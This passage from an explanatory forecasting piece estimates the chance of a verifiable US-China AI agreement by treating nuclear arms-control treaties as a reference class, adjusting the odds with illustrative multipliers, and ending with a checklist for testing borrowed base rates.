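The wording has to be this narrow because the deal on a channel for AI incidents would already count as "an agreement on AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China and the US also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. "Verifiable" excludes a promise that can't be checked, which matters because nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University. The planned dialogue on superintelligence wouldn't start the clock unless the delegations had a mandate to negotiate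 a limit.

The nuclear reference class starts with the seven major nuclear treaties, minus New START because it built on an earlier treaty. It should also include two failures, the Baruch Plan and the test ban talks of 1977 to 1980. It excludes the proposed ban on producing fissile material because the question assumes that talks properly begin, and those never did. Three of the resulting eight cases led to a signature within four years: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, SALT I and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. With the Jeffreys prior, this gives a probability of 3.5/9, or 39 percent.

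Adjustments are easiest to make to the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The multipliers here are illustrative judgements, and another forecaster could defend different ones.

| Difference from the nuclear talks | Direction | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a catastrophe may hurry leaders | Up | 1.5 |
| Nobody has yet tested a way to verify training runs between rivals | Down | 0.6 |
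| Governments must also make private companies comply | Down | 0.8 |

Together these multiply the odds by 0.72 and lower the estimate from 39 to 31 percent.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of 128 arms control agreements and finds that treaties with more verification did not have a significantly larger share of signatories that failed to ratify. If anything, the share was slightly smaller. This might make the second multiplier look too harsh, but it is little evidence on whether verification makes signing harder, because a proposal that collapsed in an argument over inspectors would never have been signed.

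With only eight cases, chance could have affected the result a lot. Using the Jeffreys prior, the 90 percent range around 39 percent runs from 15 to 66 percent, and the adjustments move it to between 11 and 58 percent. The multipliers are also guesses. If their combined effect could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the range widens to between 6 and 73 percent.

Guest's *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023) uses a weighted average to estimate that an AI agreement would take about four years. Half the weight comes from nuclear agreements and nuclear inspections, so using this estimate alongside the nuclear figures would count the same evidence twice. A better second source is his broadest class, multilateral agreements of all kinds since 1945, which took an average of 2.9 years from the first written proposal to signature.

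If a signature is equally likely at any time, an average of 2.9 years means that 75 percent of these agreements would be signed within four years. But the class contains only successful proposals, so a forecaster has to guess how many fail. If a third fail, the figure drops to 50 percent, or 42 percent after the three adjustments. If half fail, the adjusted figure is 30 percent, almost the same as the nuclear one. The two sources also overlap, since the broad class probably includes some of the nuclear treaties.

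The table shows the weighted average of the two sources if a third of proposals fail. It also includes a one-year deadline, which none of the eight nuclear talks met.

| Weight on the nuclear cases | Signed within one year | Signed within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 4 percent | 31 percent |
| 75 percent | 7 percent | 34 percent |
| 50 percent | 9 percent | 37 percent |
| 25 percent | 12 percent | 39 percent |
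| 0 percent | 15 percent | 42 percent |

For the four-year deadline, the weight matters too little to be worth arguing over. Moving all of it from one source to the other changes the answer by 11 percentage points, as much as a single decision about dates does. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks began in 1958 rather than 1965, only two of the eight cases met the deadline, and the unadjusted nuclear figure drops from 39 to 28 percent.

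The choice of weight changes the one-year forecast almost fourfold. Part of this gap comes from assuming that a signature is equally likely at any time, which makes too many treaties finish in their first few months. A forecaster who needs the one-year figure should find the actual distribution of negotiating times before choosing a weight.

If talks begin, the chance of a signature within four years is about 37 percent with equal weights. Multiplying this by Guest's 40 percent chance of serious talks gives 15 percent. Guest also thought there was a 70 percent chance that, within six months of signing, the agreement would be in force or countries would mostly be following it. Including that step lowers the forecast to 10 percent.

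Even the 70 percent may be too high if the agreement is a treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that ratification in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. They think domestic politics explains failures to ratify better than treaty design does. A less formal agreement, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, does not need that vote, but a later president can leave it more easily, as Trump did.

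### Tests for a borrowed number

The example suggests some checks to make before using any nuclear figure in a forecast about AI:

1. Write down the AI question first, with a start, a finish and a unit. If two people could disagree about whether the event has already happened, no nuclear number can answer the question.
2. Name the cause of the nuclear figure and look for it in AI. The bomb's rate of spread fails this test, because demand for the bomb was weak and demand for AI is strong.
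3. Count the independent cases. With only one, the comparison is an analogy, and any percentage that comes out of it is mostly the prior.
4. Look for the failures and add them to the class.
5. Repeat the calculation with another defensible starting date, unit or set of companions. If the answer changes severalfold, report the range and not the midpoint.
6. Compare the figure with any direct evidence about AI. Measured lags between AI models, for example, are a better guide than the Soviet lag.
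7. Choose the class and its weight before calculating the answer. A forecaster who would have rejected the same class for giving the opposite result is playing tennis.
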